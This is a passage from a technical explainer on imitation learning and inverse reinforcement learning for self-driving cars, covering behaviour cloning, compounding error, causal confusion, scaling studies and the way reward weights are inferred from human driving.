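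The loss does weight some mistakes more than others, but nobody chose the weights with safety in mind. Squared error depends on the size of a mistake, not its consequences, so passing a cyclist half a metre closer than the driver did adds as much to the loss as passing half a metre wider. Rare situations also have little effect on the average loss. If one example in 10,000 comes from a near miss, a network can handle near misses badly and still have a very low average loss.

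### ALVINN, NVIDIA's car and ChauffeurNet

ALVINN was an early neural network for steering a vehicle, described in Pomerleau (1988), *ALVINN*. It had three layers, took images from a camera and a laser range finder, and gave the direction in which to steer. Pomerleau trained it on simulated road images, and it could follow real roads under certain conditions. In Pomerleau (1991), *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, it learned from a human driver in under five minutes and steered a van at up to 20 miles per hour. According to *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a typical four-minute training run included few if any passing cars, so the network could drive erratically when one appeared.

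In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA repeated the idea with a modern network in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. The network had about 250,000 parameters and was trained on 72 hours of driving. On a typical local trip in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. NVIDIA counted each human intervention as six seconds of manual driving, so 98% means one intervention every five minutes. Like ALVINN, the network only steered, so it did not have to balance speed against safety.

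Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) built *ChauffeurNet* at Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, to choose a car's speed as well as its path. A separate perception system drew the scene from above, 80 metres on each side, with other road users as boxes. The network used this drawing to predict the car's position at ten points over the next two seconds. It had nearly 30 million training examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving, but pure imitation was not enough. For example, the network would get stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have driven round.

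They made two changes. They disturbed some of the recorded paths, so that the training data included cars drifting out of their lane or towards an obstacle, and they added to the loss:

loss = w₁ × imitation losses + w₂ × (collision loss + off-road loss + others)

The collision loss measures the overlap between the area the network predicts its car will occupy and the areas occupied by other road users. The off-road loss measures how much of the car's predicted area lies outside the road. Both are hand-written terms like those in reward functions, and someone has to choose their weights. The method still involves no trial-and-error driving, since the network trains only on recorded scenes and altered copies of them.

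The choice of weights mattered, as it does in a reward function. Bansal and colleagues compared five versions of the model in 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, with different locations and starting speeds. Four versions, including one with the added losses at full weight and one that halved the imitation weight w₁, hit the car about half the time. The fifth ignored the imitation losses in a randomly chosen half of the training examples, and it crashed in only two of the 20 runs (10%). Its average imitation weight matched that of the half-weight version, so the result depended on how the weight was applied as well as on its size. But 20 runs is a small sample, and Bansal and colleagues point out that in the fastest approaches there might not have been time for any driver to steer round the car.

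The fifth version also drove more aggressively. When it came up behind a much slower car, it tried to pass in two of the 20 runs and grazed the edge of the road. The version with half weight handled these cases better. Waymo's *Learning to drive beyond pure imitation* (2018) reports that ChauffeurNet could drive a real car at the company's private testing facility, but Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

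### Small errors that grow

Recordings mostly show competent driving, with the car near the middle of its lane. A small steering error takes a cloned policy away from those examples, as in the closed-loop test with the van, and its next prediction is then likely to be worse. Robohub's *DART noise injection for robust imitation learning* describes how ALVINN drifted to the side of the road and did not recover, because the human driver had always kept to the centre. Researchers call the mismatch between training inputs and road inputs "covariate shift", and the growing mistakes it causes "compounding error".

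In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved how bad this can get. Suppose a policy makes a wrong decision with probability ε in the situations that human drivers reach, and a drive consists of T decisions. The expected number of extra mistakes is then at most ε × T². With ten decisions a second and one mistake in 10,000, the two extreme cases look like this:

| Length of drive | Decisions | Wrong decisions if the car recovers at once | Wrong decisions if it never recovers |
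|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.06 | about 18 |
| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 0.12 | about 70 |

A one-minute drive has a 6% chance of a mistake, and the first mistake comes about halfway through on average. If every later decision is also wrong, about 300 decisions are spoiled, so the expected number of wrong decisions is 6% of 300, or 18. (The general limit for one minute is higher, at 36.) Doubling the length of the drive doubles both the chance of a first mistake and the number of decisions left to spoil, so the expected number of wrong decisions roughly quadruples. These figures are for the worst case, and real policies often do better. Human drivers also wander a little, so ordinary recordings contain many small corrections.

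A year later Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. They train a policy by behaviour cloning, let it drive, ask an expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, and add the answers to the training data for the next round. Since the data now covers the policy's own mistakes, the limit on extra mistakes becomes roughly u × ε × T, where u is the penalty for recovering from one wrong decision, counted in mistakes. If u is 20, the limit is 1.2 for one minute and 2.4 for two. However, ε is now measured in the situations the policy gets itself into, where it may well be higher. In a racing game, the policy no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of DAgger, whereas recording more ordinary laps barely improved plain cloning.

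DAgger is hard to use on public roads because a half-trained policy has to drive the car into dangerous situations. The expert also has to give the right steering angle without feeling the car respond to it. *Deep AutoRally*, a project on high-speed driving with a small robot car, found that DAgger improved results on tasks with clear objectives, where a planning algorithm could act as the expert. For complex tasks with a human expert, it found ordinary training on a fixed set of recordings preferable.

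Engineers can avoid both problems by creating artificial examples of mistakes and how to correct them. Pomerleau shifted ALVINN's camera images sideways in software and corrected the steering to match. NVIDIA mounted extra cameras to the left and right and labelled their images with steering that would bring the car back to the centre. For ChauffeurNet, Bansal and colleagues moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60° and fitted a smooth curve back to the original route. They gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

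In 20 simulated runs, the car started off-centre before a bend. The version trained without disturbances never recovered. The version with only disturbances added recovered in half the runs, those with lower starting speeds. The two versions that also had the added losses and less emphasis on imitation recovered every time. The path back to the lane was a smooth curve that no driver had driven, so these versions partly learned the engineers' idea of a good recovery.

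Another option is to disturb the car while a person is driving it and record how the driver corrects it. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues did this in the CARLA simulator for their 2018 paper, *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*. Their policy completed 88% of its trips in the town where it had trained and 64% in a new one. When trained without the disturbances, it completed 56% and 22%.

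### Takeovers as training data

Companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver already have a source of corrections. If the car pulls out from behind a van too early, the driver brakes and steers back, and the recording shows how to recover from a situation a careful driver would not have got into. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng et al., 2024) describes two methods that use such takeovers. In human-gated DAgger, the person decides when to step in and has full control while correcting the car, so they don't have to name the right steering angle without driving. Intervention weighted regression also learns from takeovers, and gives them extra weight because they are rare compared with uneventful driving.

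Takeovers also show something about how drivers weigh safety, speed and comfort. A driver who brakes wants more caution, and one who accelerates because the car has waited too long wants more progress. However, drivers put up with many small faults, so a slightly jerky ride may never lead to a takeover. They also tend to react after a mistake has begun, so the data shows how to recover from mistakes more often than how to avoid them.

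Huang and colleagues tested their own method in simulation. Their policy explores by itself and learns from a person who steps in when it gets into danger. They report safer driving than with standard imitation and reinforcement learning, as well as less disruption to the traffic behind. They call the method reward-free, but it uses penalties they chose for takeovers and for disturbing other traffic. The simulated tests also carry no risk of injury when the person reacts late. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that supervising for long periods exhausts people, which would presumably make late reactions more common on real roads.

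### Mistaking a symptom for a cause

A network can learn to predict a driver's actions from something that accompanies them but doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes a dashboard light showing when the brakes are on. In the recordings, the light is on in almost every frame in which the driver is braking, so it predicts braking better than the pedestrian ahead does. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on will never start braking.

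"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments in several simulated tasks, including the racing game Enduro. In one version of each game, the screen showed the player's previous action. Networks trained on these screens predicted the expert's moves about as well as networks trained on normal screens, or better, but played worse. The networks that saw the previous action had learned largely to repeat it, which works for most frames of a recording because people seldom change what they are doing from one frame to the next.

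A car's recent motion has the same effect as the printed action. The small network, for example, predicted stops from the car's falling speed. Bansal and colleagues explain that a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down, and so never stop there when the network is driving.

ChauffeurNet hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples so that the network had to learn to brake from other inputs. Bansal and colleagues tested the finished policy in 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop sign, and in another 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them. The drawback of hiding past motion is that it also helps the policy drive smoothly.

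De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could work with any selection of inputs, so that they could test which inputs were misleading instead of guessing. They compared selections either by letting the policy act and scoring the results, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where different selections led to different actions. Both methods need information beyond the original recordings, because if the dashboard light and the pedestrian always appear together, the recordings can't show which of them made the driver brake.

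### The car that stops and stays stopped

Cloned policies can also fail to set off again after a stop. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem. A 30-second wait at a red light, recorded at ten frames a second, produces 300 frames. The car stays still in 299 of them and starts to move in one. A network can therefore be right on 99.7% of these frames by learning to keep a stationary car stationary, whatever the colour of the light. If the policy then stops for any reason, even by mistake, its low speed tends to keep it from moving again.

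This is a form of causal confusion. A stationary car seldom causes a collision, so a test that counts only crashes and ignores speed could rate the faulty policy as very safe.

Codevilla and colleagues trained policies in CARLA on datasets of up to 100 hours. The share of runs that failed because of inertia tended to rise with the amount of data, since longer recordings contained more of the same pattern. To reduce these failures, they trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image. This makes the network more likely to use visual cues to how fast a car should be going, such as an empty road or a green light. The added task made inertia failures less common but did not eliminate them.

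Engineers can also change the training data. Bansal and colleagues removed stretches in which the car stood still for a long time. Predicting that the car will stay still then does less to reduce the network's training error. But the removal also leaves fewer examples of drivers waiting patiently, which could make a policy more likely to move when it should wait. ChauffeurNet still got stuck occasionally when it had to edge past an obstacle.

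### Averaging two good choices into a bad one

Squared error also works badly when good drivers disagree. Suppose there is a box in the middle of a wide, empty road, and half the recorded drivers steer 10° to the left to avoid it while the other half steer 10° to the right. If the network always predicts left, it is exactly right half the time and 20° off the other half, so its average loss is (0 + 400)/2 = 200. If it predicts straight ahead, it is always 10° off, which gives the lowest possible average loss, 100, but steers the car into the box.

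The network also averages the drivers' choices in the example with the van. If half the drivers wait and half pull out at 20 km/h, the network predicts 10 km/h. The car then edges into the other lane, where it blocks the oncoming car and moves too slowly to get past the van. This is both dangerous and slow, even though each recorded driver struck a reasonable balance between safety and speed.

Averaging happens only when the input does not show which choice the driver will make, so one remedy is to add the missing information. At a junction, some recorded drivers may turn left and others right because they are going to different places. In their 2018 CARLA study, Codevilla and colleagues gave the network a command such as "turn left" along with the camera image. The network completed 88% of trips in the training town, compared with 20% for a network without commands. This difference does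 not measure the effect of averaging alone, because the network without commands had no way of knowing its destination.

Commands do not help when drivers with the same destination act differently, as they do behind the van, so engineers replace the single prediction with a probability for each option. ChauffeurNet divides the area around the car into small squares, predicts how likely the car is to be in each one next, and picks the most likely. If waiting and going are both probable and stopping halfway is not, the policy waits or goes.

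Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, use a more elaborate method at Waymo. Their network builds a trajectory one small movement at a time, choosing each from a fixed list according to its predicted probability, much as a language model chooses words. To plan, it generates 128 trajectories in this way and follows the one with the lowest value of

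average distance to the other trajectories − α × (its progress − average progress)

With α = 0, the car follows the trajectory most similar to the others. Suppose 70 of the 128 trajectories wait behind the van and 58 go round it. The two groups are 15 metres apart on average over the planning period, and going round gains 30 metres. With α = 0, the waiting trajectories have the lower value, 6.8 against 8.2, so the car waits. It goes round the van once α exceeds about 0.05.

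This adds a hand-set weight on progress to a policy that otherwise comes entirely from imitation. Baniodeh and colleagues tuned α separately for each network because policies trained on the same recordings can differ in how assertive they are. They wanted all the networks to strike a similar balance between getting much farther than the human driver and falling far short in the same situations, and did not base α on how fast they thought a car should drive.

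### What more data can fix

The loss function causes the averaging, so more data does not fix it. If a million drivers split evenly between left and right, the average is still straight ahead. Whether more data helps with the other failures depends on what the added recordings contain. A larger dataset will include more skids, swerves and recoveries, but it may also include many more red lights.

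The largest public study of the question is the one by Baniodeh and colleagues. Their dataset holds 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers over 5.6 million miles, with no autonomous driving in it. They trained 84 networks of between 900,000 and 118 million parameters to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once, then examined how the prediction loss fell as they increased the amount of computation C used in training. A curve of the following form fitted well:

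loss = a × Cᵇ + L∞

Here b is negative, so the first part shrinks as C grows, by the same fraction for each tenfold increase in computation. The constant L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and including it clearly improved the fit. Some of this remaining loss may arise because people are unpredictable. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited size of the dataset, overlaps between its examples and the simplified description of each scene also contribute.

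They found that the best way to use ten times more computation is to make the network about 4.3 times larger and train it on 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computation, the best driving network was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed far more data. They think this may be because most driving data is uneventful, so a network needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

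The networks also did better when they controlled the car. Baniodeh and colleagues gave each one a route and let it drive 30-second simulated scenes, in which some of the other road users followed their recordings and others reacted. Failures fell steadily with computation, again towards a constant. Prediction and driving therefore improved together as the size and training of a single design grew. Earlier comparisons, including the one by Wang and colleagues, had found little connection between prediction error and closed-loop driving, but they compared systems with different designs.

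A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver. The study reports these three outcomes as one total, so it shows that larger networks drove more like Waymo's safety drivers, but not how much of the improvement was in collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues also say that they would need a much wider range of computation to establish that closed-loop performance follows this kind of curve.

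A car's sensors also record the vehicles around it, which provides a cheaper source of demonstrations. For networks trained only on other road users and tested on predicting the Waymo car, ten observed miles were as useful as two to three miles driven by the safety driver. All the observations came from Waymo's own cars on the same streets, so footage from elsewhere may be less useful.

Smaller studies give less encouraging results. Codevilla and colleagues got their best results in most CARLA tests with 10 hours of data and did worse with 100, which they attributed to a lack of variety in the data. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that extra data affected closed-loop scores and open-loop error differently, and that adding data alone does not improve planning indefinitely.

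In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the networks to see what they had learned from extra data. Their cloned policy improved until it had trained on about 20,000 nine-second scenes, then levelled off. That is only 50 hours of driving, about a nine-thousandth of Waymo's dataset, and their network was simple, so the plateau is weak evidence of what a company could achieve. Their tests of how the policy used its data are more informative.

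In one test, researchers removed other vehicles from the scene at random. With every other vehicle gone, the policy left the road more often and made less progress, even though driving alone ought to be easier. It had apparently learned to rely on traffic, perhaps as a clue to where the road goes, which is another case of confusing a symptom with a cause. Policies trained on more scenes lost less performance, but they still lost some.

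In another test, Jeon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to extract the network's predicted positions of nearby vehicles from its internal values. With more training data, the network became better at ignoring distant vehicles but did not reliably pick out those about to come closer. In scenes that ended in a crash, the colliding vehicle stood out clearly only in the last second, too late to avoid it. A policy they trained by reinforcement learning crashed far less often but showed a similar delay.

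They also edited the network's internal values to change its prediction of where a nearby vehicle would go. The cloned policy's planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases, often to a safer one. This suggests that the policy can often plan a path around a dangerous vehicle if it predicts the danger in time, although the test measured the path inside the network and the car never drove it.

If most additional recordings show cars going straight, engineers may gain more by choosing their data than by collecting more of it. Xu and colleagues argue that large volumes of ordinary driving bring rapidly diminishing returns, and propose scoring each scene by its value for training:

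value = w₁ × risk + w₂ × the network's uncertainty + w₃ × rarity

Engineers would set these three weights by hand. A cloned policy's balance between caution and progress comes from how often each choice appears in its data, so a larger weight on risk could change how cautiously the car drives, even though the training loss still has no term for safety.

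## Working out the reward from how people drive

A cloned policy may learn that half of drivers pull out round a parked van when the oncoming car is six seconds away. That threshold combines how much drivers value saving time with how much they dislike the risk, so it is a poor guide to a street where waiting would take a minute instead of ten seconds. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the two preferences separately. If the estimates are sound, a planner can apply them where nobody has recorded any driving, and engineers can read and change them.

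### From choices to weights

Engineers start by choosing features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory that drivers might care about, such as the time it saves or the hardest braking it needs. The reward is usually a weighted sum of these features, as in a hand-written reward, but the weights are not yet known. They then assume that drivers choose higher-reward trajectories more often, but not always. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

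Most work on driving uses the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. With R for the reward of a trajectory, it sets

probability of a trajectory = exp(R) / (sum of exp(R) over all available trajectories)

Under this distribution, one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. Many distributions would reproduce the drivers' average features. This one has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability most evenly, so it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

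Suppose drivers are stuck behind a slow lorry. When overtaking would save 4 seconds, they wait 90% of the time, and when it would save 10 seconds, they wait half the time. Give waiting a reward of 0 and overtaking a reward of a × (seconds saved) − b, where b is the cost of the risk and is the same in both situations. The model then says that the odds of overtaking equal exp(reward), which gives two equations:

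4a − b = ln(10/90) = −2.2

10a − b = ln(50/50) = 0

Subtracting the first from the second gives 6a = 2.2, so a is about 0.37 per second saved and b is about 3.7. Dividing b by a shows that drivers treat the risk as equivalent to losing 10 seconds. The weights also predict choices in new situations. If overtaking would save 15 seconds, they predict that about 86% of drivers would overtake.

The first situation alone would have fitted endless pairs of weights. All the pairs in this table predict that 90% of drivers wait when overtaking saves 4 seconds:

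| Value of a second (a) | Cost of the risk (b) | Risk measured in seconds | Predicted share overtaking to save 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | no saving is enough | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 26 | 17% |
| 0.37 | 3.7 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 98% |

The second situation makes it possible to separate the two weights because the time saved changed while the risk stayed the same. On real roads the two often change together. Passing three lorries saves more time than passing one, but the driver also spends longer in the wrong lane. If the risk always grew in proportion to the time saved, no amount of data could separate the weights.

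With a dozen weights and thousands of scenes, a computer starts from arbitrary weights and improves them in small steps. The gradient, which gives the direction of each step, is simple:

gradient for a weight = drivers' average for that feature − model's average for that feature

In the example, suppose both situations are equally common and both weights start at zero. The model then overtakes half the time, while the drivers do so in only 30% of cases. The difference, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, makes the weight on risk negative. The model also saves 3.5 seconds on average and the drivers only 2.7, so the first step lowers the weight on time saved as well. That weight rises again once the model overtakes too rarely when doing so would save 10 seconds. The steps end when the model's average risk and average time saved both match the drivers'.

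A car has infinitely many possible trajectories, so the sum in the model can't be computed exactly. Programs generate a limited set of candidate trajectories and sum over those to approximate it.

### From a driving simulator to taxi routes

In Abbeel and Ng's 2004 experiment, which came before the maximum-entropy model, a person demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each on a simulated three-lane motorway. The program looked for reward weights under which the demonstration scored better than every policy found so far, trained a new policy on those weights, and repeated. The policies reproduced all five styles, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. The method recovers whatever the demonstrator seems to want, whether or not it is safe.

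*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls these results promising but names the ambiguity of the reward as the main problem. Abbeel and Ng's partial answer was to match the demonstrator's average features. Two policies with the same average features have the same return under any weights on those features, so the matching policy does as well as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are. This is enough to copy a driving style in the place where it was recorded, but not to interpret the weights or use them on a different road, as the last column of the table above illustrates.

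Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy model to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving. The model's features included road types and turns. The most probable route under the learned weights shared about 79% of its length with the route the driver took, compared with about 72% for the route expected to be fastest. So the taxi drivers cared about more than time, but the experiment covered only their choice of streets and didn't examine how they drove along them.

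In 2015 Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used the method to learn individual driving styles from demonstrations. To avoid adding up many trajectories, they computed the single best one under the current weights and compared its features with the driver's. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Huang, Wu and Lv object that this may assume too much, since people often drive less than perfectly and may have several equally good options. In the lorry example, a model that uses only the best trajectory never predicts overtaking to save 4 seconds, so it can't account for the 10% of drivers who do overtake.

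### Learned weights against an expert's

Inverse reinforcement learning could save engineers from adjusting reward weights until the driving looks right. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) tested this on a prototype car at Volkswagen in *Driving with Style*. Their planner produces about 4,000 candidate trajectories at each step and scores them on 12 features, including acceleration, jerk, distance from the lane centre and closeness to the kerb. One feature discourages creeping forward where a full stop would be better.

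A motion-planning expert had tuned the planner's reward weights for general driving. Rosbach and colleagues learned new weights from human drives, separately for straight and curvy roads, and measured how far the planner's chosen trajectory was from a human's on test roads. When learning began from the expert's weights, the average distance fell by 22% on the straight road and 4% on the curvy one. When learning began from random weights, which are easy to improve on, the distance fell by 73% and 43%.

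Rosbach and colleagues conclude that learned weights outperform expert-tuned ones. That is true by their measure, but the measure favours weights trained to reproduce a human's path, and the expert had to use a single set of weights for every kind of road. The 4% gain on the curvy road is also small. The strongest practical result may be that a computer could start from random weights and reach usable ones without an expert. But the team recorded only static scenes, with object recognition switched off, so the experiment provides no evidence about how much risk from other traffic is acceptable to save a second.

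### Recorded motorway traffic

Huang, Wu and Lv did include other traffic. They used 15 minutes of recordings from a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 during the morning rush, and picked 100 vehicles at random, half of which changed lanes. Their features covered speed, acceleration, jerk, closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, collisions, and how hard the manoeuvre would make other drivers brake. For each vehicle they took 50 five-second segments, fitted the weights to 35 and tested them on the other 15.

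They compared weights fitted to each driver with one set shared by all drivers, a standard rule-based model, and the assumption that a car keeps its speed. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions after five seconds:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weights fitted to each driver | 2.07 m |
| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Rule-based model | 4.50 m |
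| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

Fitted weights are clearly better at predicting these drivers, but the table makes the difference look larger than it is. Each reward model was scored on the closest of its three most probable trajectories, whereas the rule-based model was scored on a single trajectory. The personal weights had a further advantage, because many test pieces contain seconds already used for fitting. A vehicle took only 50 to 70 seconds to cross the study area, so fifty pieces of five seconds must overlap.

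The personal weights are easy to interpret. One driver's put speed above comfort and counted heavily against making others brake. The model gave a probability of nearly 75% that this driver would overtake by moving into the right-hand lane, where nobody would have to slow down, and the driver did. (Whether passengers want a car that drives as they do is a separate question.)

Huang and colleagues also tried removing the feature for other drivers' braking, and the error of the shared weights rose from 2.68 to 3.41 metres. People evidently take some account of the trouble they cause other drivers, and a list of features limited to the driver's own safety, speed and comfort would have left this out.

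### On the streets of Las Vegas

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents DriveIRL, a planner built at the self-driving car company Motional. It generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the lane. An optional safety filter removes dangerous candidates, and a small neural network then gives each remaining one a reward. The network was trained on part of a 556-hour collection of human driving in Las Vegas. The planner controls speed and following distance but does not change lanes.

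In 3,000 simulated scenes, DriveIRL without the filter collided in 0.3% and a rule-based planner in 0.5%. But the rule-based planner scored higher for comfort, at 0.90 compared with DriveIRL's 0.83. Human drivers scored 0.98. The simulation exaggerates jerk in some cases, so DriveIRL may be smoother in a real car.

On the Las Vegas Strip, DriveIRL drove 8.8 miles autonomously without the filter, and the safety driver intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove 6.9 miles with no such interventions. A planner that averaged one intervention every 4.4 miles would have about a 20% chance of driving 6.9 miles without any, so the difference could easily be luck.

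Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, ran a much larger test at the same company. They kept the idea of a learned reward and changed how the planner finds its candidates. TreeIRL simulates many sequences of speeding up and slowing down, spends more effort on the promising ones, and passes up to 100 trajectories to the learned reward. The search itself uses a hand-written reward, with a weight of 10 for collisions, 0.2 for acceleration and 0.1 for departing from the speed limit. Tomov and colleagues compared four planners on public roads:

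| Planner | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per case of driving too slowly | Miles per case of jerky driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL: learned reward, fixed candidates | 1.43 | 5.85 | 6.43 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 6.76 | 2.84 | 2.20 |
| Search with hand-written reward only | 7.68 | none in 115.8 | 2.83 |
| TreeIRL: search, then learned reward | 17.89 | 134.2 | 13.42 |

The learned reward alone was the least safe of the four. The hand-written search needed about a fifth as many takeovers per mile, but drove jerkily. Using the learned reward to choose among the trajectories the search had found cut takeovers by more than half compared with the search alone, and made jerky driving much rarer. This is probably because the search rules out dangerous options, which are rare in the recordings. The learned reward then only has to choose between gentle and abrupt versions of a reasonable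 plan, and the recordings contain plenty of evidence for that choice.

The safety figures are rough because TreeIRL and the hand-written search each had only about 15 takeovers, and a takeover reflects the safety driver's judgement. Tomov and colleagues replayed the takeovers in simulation and found that many would not have ended in a collision. The planners also differed much less in simulation, where they hit something in front of them in 3% to 5% of difficult scenes. All four planners drove only along a given lane, so none had to decide whether to pull out round a parked van.

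### What engineers still choose

With inverse reinforcement learning, engineers don't have to set each weight by hand, but they still make many of the choices that determine the result, starting with which features to use.

DriveIRL's developers removed features one at a time and tested the planner in 1,000 simulated scenes. The planner collided in 0.1% of scenes with all its features and in 5.5% without time to collision, although it had learned from the same human driving. If a feature is missing, the computer fits the drivers' choices using the others. In the lorry example, suppose that it rained in most of the recordings where overtaking would have saved 10 seconds, and that rain is not a feature. The drivers' caution in the rain would then look like indifference to saving time.

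Engineers also decide what counts as the driver's choice, which is less visible than setting a reward weight but affects driving just as much. The human's exact path is not among DriveIRL's candidates, so training treats the closest candidate as the correct answer. The developers first excluded candidates that might be unsafe, and without this step collisions rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. For TreeIRL, Tomov and colleagues weighted differences in speed five times as heavily as usual when finding the closest candidate.

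At the other extreme, *SocialTraj* (2025) infers a single number for each recorded trajectory, the driver's social value orientation. This is an angle that expresses how much weight the driver gives to other people's interests relative to their own, and the model uses it to predict traffic. One number is easier to estimate from a short recording than a dozen, but one is enough only because the designers fixed the rest of the reward in advance.

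A neural network can do part of the work of choosing features. In 2015 Wulfmeier and colleagues extended the maximum-entropy model to deep networks, which can learn their own features from less processed input. TreeIRL's scoring network also uses a learned description of the scene. Huang and colleagues chose a weighted sum for their study because they thought a network might be harder to interpret and less reliable in new conditions. People can't inspect such a network to find, for example, that the risk of overtaking is worth 10 seconds. A more flexible reward also makes the ambiguity worse, because it can fit the same choices in more ways.

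Some ambiguity about the reward remains however much driving people record. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding extra rewards of a certain form leaves the best policy unchanged, so observing that policy can't reveal whether the driver's reward includes them. A reward of zero for everything also fits any behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good. The maximum-entropy model rules out the zero reward, since under that reward it would predict that drivers choose at random. But it does so by assuming that drivers make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them. If a driver waits because they failed to notice a gap, the model treats this as a preference for waiting.

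### The price of a crash

The safety weight matters most, but recordings of ordinary driving contain the least information about it. If collisions are one of the features and the recorded drivers never crash, the drivers' average for that feature is 0. The model gives every candidate some probability, including those that crash, so its average is slightly above 0. Each gradient step therefore increases the penalty for crashing, and no value of the penalty makes this stop. In practice the penalty stops growing when training ends, or when a separate term that discourages large weights balances the gradient, so its final size depends more on the engineers' settings than on the drivers.

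Huang and colleagues avoided this by fixing the collision weight at −10, which they found gave more accurate predictions than learning it. A trajectory with a full unit of collision is then about 22,000 times less probable than an otherwise equally good one, compared with 485 million times at a weight of −20. Thirty-five short recordings of a driver who never crashes aren't enough to determine which weight is closer to the truth, and the difference hardly matters for predicting ordinary traffic.

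It matters a great deal if a planner uses the weight to decide how much risk to take. In the lorry example, where a second is worth 0.37 points, a penalty of 10 would make a certain crash as bad as a delay of 27 seconds. Huang and colleagues scaled their features differently, so that figure doesn't apply to their model, but the example shows that a weight that predicts normal driving very well can still absurdly understate how bad a crash is.

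The 10 seconds in the overtaking example aren't enough to set the penalty for a crash either. They are the time drivers would give up to avoid the risk of overtaking once, so the penalty also depends on how likely a crash is. If the chance is one in 100,000, the drivers' behaviour implies that a crash is as bad as losing 1 million seconds, or about 12 days. If it is one in a million, the figure is 116 days. The recordings show how often drivers overtake but not how dangerous they believe it is, and many drivers have probably never thought of the danger as a number.

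Examples of worse driving can help in learning a reward if someone labels them as worse. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes methods for learning a reward from ranked demonstrations of varying quality. Ranking a near miss below a patient wait gives direct evidence about risk. People can also compare pairs of trajectories without driving either one, though developers more often use this approach to correct a policy they have already cloned.

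### Adversarial imitation

In adversarial imitation, nobody has to list features. Engineers train two networks against each other. The first, called the discriminator, receives pieces of driving and estimates the probability D that a human produced each one. The second is the policy, which drives in simulation and earns more reward the higher D is. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) gives the usual objective. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

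average of log D over human driving + average of log(1 − D) over the policy's driving

Suppose the policy has learned to edge past the van at 10 km/h, halfway between the drivers who waited and those who went. No human did that, so D is low and the policy gets little reward. It gets more by waiting or by going at a normal speed. The method can therefore correct the averaging that squared error causes. The policy also drives during training, so it has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes such methods as inherently closed-loop for this reason. However, they need a simulator with believable traffic, whereas behaviour cloning does not.

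The best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains the policy to reach the same situations and take the same actions as often as people do. It is not designed to recover a reward that can be inspected or reused. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator cannot distinguish the policy from a human, so D is 0.5 everywhere and contains no information about how drivers weigh speed against safety. A later version, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, structures the discriminator so that a reward can be extracted from it and reused, including for cars that handle differently.

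The discriminator can also rely on differences that don't matter. Huang and colleagues had to smooth their motorway recordings because the human tracks were too noisy to match the planner's clean curves. A discriminator trained on the raw tracks could have identified the humans by the noise alone, and the policy would then have earned reward for jittery motion.

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) reports a more serious problem in simulated traffic trained by the adversarial inverse method. As the discriminator improved, the reward did less to discourage crashing. A common form of the reward is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the driving is human. When D is 10%, the policy loses 2.2 points at every step, and a crash stops the losses by ending the drive. To fix this, the designers added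 a hand-written reward for continuing to drive, which grows as the discriminator rates the driving more likely to be artificial. The paper classes this term as reward shaping.

### Checks and safety limits

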